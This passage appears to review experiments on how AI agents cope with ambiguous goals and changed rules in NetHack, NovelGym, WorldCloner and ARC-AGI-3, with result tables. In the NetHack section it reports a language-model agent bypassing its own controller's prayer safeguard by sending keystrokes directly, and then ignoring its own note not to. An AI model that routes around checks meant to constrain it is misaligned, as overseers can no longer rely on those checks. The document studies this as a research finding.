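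Two games in the paper show how much a score can depend on whether a model follows its own rules. NetHack draws an open door in a side wall with the same character as some walls. GPT-5.6 Sol had written a route planner that never treated such a door as passable. In one game, the model kicked the open door, declared the level sealed and finished with 119 points. The controller that Opus 5.5 had written also got stuck at this door, but the model used the game's travel command to reach a square on the other side and went on to score 15,718.

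The same freedom led Opus 5.5 to lose an earlier game. Praying heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed too recently. The model had written a controller that refused risky prayers, but it bypassed the controller by sending keystrokes directly, and its character died with 576 points. It then added a note to pray only through the controller. In later runs, the model still sometimes ignored the note and its character died. AutoAscend can't ignore its prayer rule, which is part of the program that chooses its actions, but it also can't work around a faulty rule during a game.

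These agents also mix two of the kinds, language-model and symbolic. In that high-scoring round, 97% of Opus 5.5's commands ran its own tools, so rules written by a language model determined many of the individual moves. Claude Opus 5 had about three times as much tool code in the same round but scored lower, averaging 1,919.

### NovelGym: changing the rules after training

Unlike NetHack, where the rules stay the same from game to game, NovelGym changes the rules after the agents have mastered a task. The agent moves around a small grid, gathers materials, trades, and crafts a pogo stick in 13 steps. Goel and colleagues compared reinforcement-learning agents with agents that plan and use reinforcement learning when an action fails. Every agent succeeded every time before the rules changed.

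The two main measures are

immediate loss = success rate before the change − success rate just after it

time to adapt = steps of practice after the change until performance meets a set standard

If an agent's success rate falls from 100% to 59%, the immediate loss is 0.41. A third measure is the success rate after adaptation, which is low if the agent settles on a poor solution.

The planning agents use a method from *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022). A planner produces a sequence of operators, and after each action the agent checks whether the expected effects have occurred. If they have not, it starts a reinforcement learner for that step only. The learner gets a reward for producing the failed operator's effects or reaching another state from which the planner can continue. The agent then returns to its plan and stores the new skill for the next time that operator fails.

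Suppose a fence now surrounds the trees. The plan works until the agent tries to reach a tree, and the learner then has to discover only that it should break the fence. The agents without a planner had to adjust a policy that covered the whole task. Here are the results for the simpler version of each agent, averaged over ten runs:

| Change | Planner with learning: immediate loss | Planner with learning: steps to adapt | Learning alone: immediate loss | Learning alone: steps to adapt |
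|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees now need an axe | 0.69 | 68,160 | 1.00 | 114,240 |
| Trader must be one square further away | 0.50 | 96,480 | 0.94 | 350,880 |
| Fence around the trees | 0.41 | 66,400 | 1.00 | 701,760 |
| Crafting table on fire | 1.00 | 252,000 | 1.00 | 127,200 |
| Chest containing all the materials | none | did not adapt | 0.01 | 24,000 (fixed) |

A second version of each agent earned extra reward for exploring surprising situations. With the fence, these agents needed 69,120 steps if they had a planner and 854,400 if they didn't, so the planner reduced the steps about tenfold, as it had in the first version.

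The paper claims that the planning agents adapted faster to every change, but its own results contradict this for the fire. Plain reinforcement learning needed about half as many steps as either planning agent, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. To put out the fire, an agent has to fetch a bucket of water and take it to the table. The planning agent's learner gets no reward until it has done the whole job, which may explain why it took so long.

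The planning agents also found longer solutions. After adapting to the fence, they needed roughly 160 to 170 more steps per attempt than before, while the agents without a planner needed roughly 70 to 90 more. The pattern was the same for the other harmful changes. (The paper's formula for this measure has the opposite sign, but lower values are better in its table and discussion.) A robot that performs a task thousands of times might therefore be better off adapting more slowly if that leads to a shorter routine.

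The planning agents never discovered the chest, although opening it would have given them all the materials at once. Their old plan still worked, so no action failed and the learner never started. Reinforcement learning alone also made little use of the chest, saving only about three steps per attempt.

The agents started with very different amounts of prior knowledge. The planning agents had a hand-written PDDL description, while the others needed 4 million training steps to reach the same success rate. The comparison is useful for studying how agents repair an existing skill, but it doesn't measure the total human work and computation needed to build each agent.

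### Noticing a change when nothing fails

An agent could detect a wider range of changes if it compared every observation with a prediction. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, WorldCloner. It learns rules from experience, each predicting the effect of an action in a range of situations. If the same rule fails twice in a row, the system flags a change in the world.

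Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner, which models the world with rules, with PPO, which learns without a world model, and DreamerV2, which uses a neural one. Suppose a yellow key used to open a door and now only a blue one does. Once learning is switched on, WorldCloner can correct its rule after the first failure with the yellow key. The neural policy that chooses its actions needs more practice, so WorldCloner trains it on a mix of 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated with the corrected rules.

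| Steps needed to adapt | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |

WorldCloner learned about the key more slowly than DreamerV2 but needed far fewer policy updates. The results are averages of only three runs.

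When the lava became safe, it opened a shorter route to the goal. DreamerV2 never found this route because its model still predicted disaster there, so its policy stayed away. The old route still worked, just as the old plan did after the chest appeared. Even PPO and WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. Learning agents, like planners, can therefore miss new opportunities. An agent that has stopped exploring gets no evidence of a better option, and it can't check its predictions against observations in places it never visits.

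Measures of adaptation can also hide such failures. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compares exploration methods by their time to adapt, counting only runs that mastered the task both before and after the change. If one method adapts in 100,000 steps in two of ten runs and never adapts in the rest, while another takes 200,000 steps in all ten, the first looks twice as fast by this measure. The share of runs that adapted therefore has to be reported alongside it, as Balloch does. Another of his measures adds the final reward on the first task to the total reward collected during the second, so slow adaptation lowers the score even if the agent eventually recovers.

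Goel and colleagues did not include a language model in NovelGym. The closest system among those described earlier is PSALM-V, in which a language model guesses why an action failed and corrects the operator. It might recognise that a water bucket can put out a fire without 100,000 steps of practice, because its pretraining covers buckets and fires. But PSALM-V also reacts only after an action fails, so it would probably miss the chest. Its results are not directly comparable with those in the table because they come from a different simulated environment.

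### ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated goal

In NovelGym the agent always knows that its goal is to make a pogo stick. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents turn-based games with no instructions or stated objective. A player must try actions, work out their effects and infer what completes a level. People can solve all the games. As *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) explains, the scoring compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people need, so finishing a level by trying everything earns less credit than finishing it as efficiently as a person.

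A conventional planner can't play these games without help, because it has neither operators nor a goal, but other kinds of search can. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that needed no training and was entered in the 2025 preview. It builds a graph of the game states it has seen and the actions that connect them, and uses the graph to explore systematically. It completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six games and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents based on the leading language models. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned during play which actions were likely to change the screen.

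In the preview, both search and learning beat language models. A large part of such games is keeping track of what one has already tried, which a graph does perfectly. But systematic exploration becomes impractical when a game has too many possible states, and a graph of past states doesn't indicate what the goal might be.

Language models improved quickly in 2026. The first score below comes from the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, and the others come from two ARC Prize Foundation pages, "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) and "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026).

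| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two scores are for the same model on the same day. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models because its Standard harness is the same for every provider. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. A game can produce far more observations than a model can usefully keep in its context, so the harness has to shorten or drop some of them. If it drops the fact that a red tile ended the previous level, the model has to discover this again, and the additional actions lower its score.

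The 37.2-point difference may depend on the model as well as the harness, since a weaker model might gain much less from the same features. Researchers would have to run several models with each harness to separate the two effects. A large gain from the harness fits the earlier grid-map tests, in which weaker models did much better when the harness kept the map for them.

The Standard harness figure is better for comparing models, while the result with the provider's own software may matter more to someone choosing a complete product. Neither figure establishes how language models compare with search or learning, because the preview used six games and an earlier generation of models. A fair comparison would run the graph search and StochasticGoose on the current private games, with the same limit on actions.

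Scores on the public games, which anyone can download, are weaker evidence than scores on the private ones. Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that simple tricks can get through all 25 public games. Ten took a single blind action, and eight took the same action repeated many times. But his own random player scored zero on the same games, so getting through them this way can't be as easy as he suggests. Developers can also practise on the public games.

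ARC-AGI-3 rewards a different response to a missing goal than *AM-Bench* does. A player has nobody to ask, and a wrong move usually uses up only an action, so experimenting is the sensible way to find out what to do. An agent that experiments this way on a company's files could delete something important before it learns what its user wants. A high score on these games therefore doesn't show that an agent will ask when it should.

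### Typical failures by kind of agent

The table below combines these results with those of the earlier experiments. "Typical" means that the failure follows from how the agent chooses its actions and that researchers have observed it or derived it from the design. Many of the experiments set out to produce the failure, so "typical" doesn't mean frequent. A hybrid can fail in more than one of these ways. For example, an agent such as Opus 5.5 in NetHack can write a faulty rule and also ignore a sound one.

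| | Logic-based agent | Reinforcement-learning agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Satisfies the written goal in a way the user did not intend | Pursues a substitute goal that earned the same reward in training | Chooses one reading and acts on it without asking |
| Uncertainty about the world | Treats unrecorded facts as false, or gives no probability to a possibility that the designer left out | Repeats an action that has just failed, because it expects to know the right one | Acts before looking, or treats a guess as a fact in later steps |
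| Shift | Has no operator for a new object, or relies on an operator whose effects have changed | Loses its skill, or keeps its skill and pursues the wrong goal | Applies familiar names and rules where they no longer hold, or fails to find a substitute for a broken tool |
| Is the failure visible? | Often, if the search finds no plan or the agent checks the effects of its actions; not if the written goal is wrong | Seldom, because the policy produces an action for any input | Sometimes, because the agent can ask or report a problem but often does neither |
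| Measure that exposes it | Comparison of the outcome with the intended goal, and immediate loss after a change | Return in unseen environments, including some that separate goals or cues that coincided in training | Success on the same task with names changed or details removed, with wrong actions and questions counted separately |
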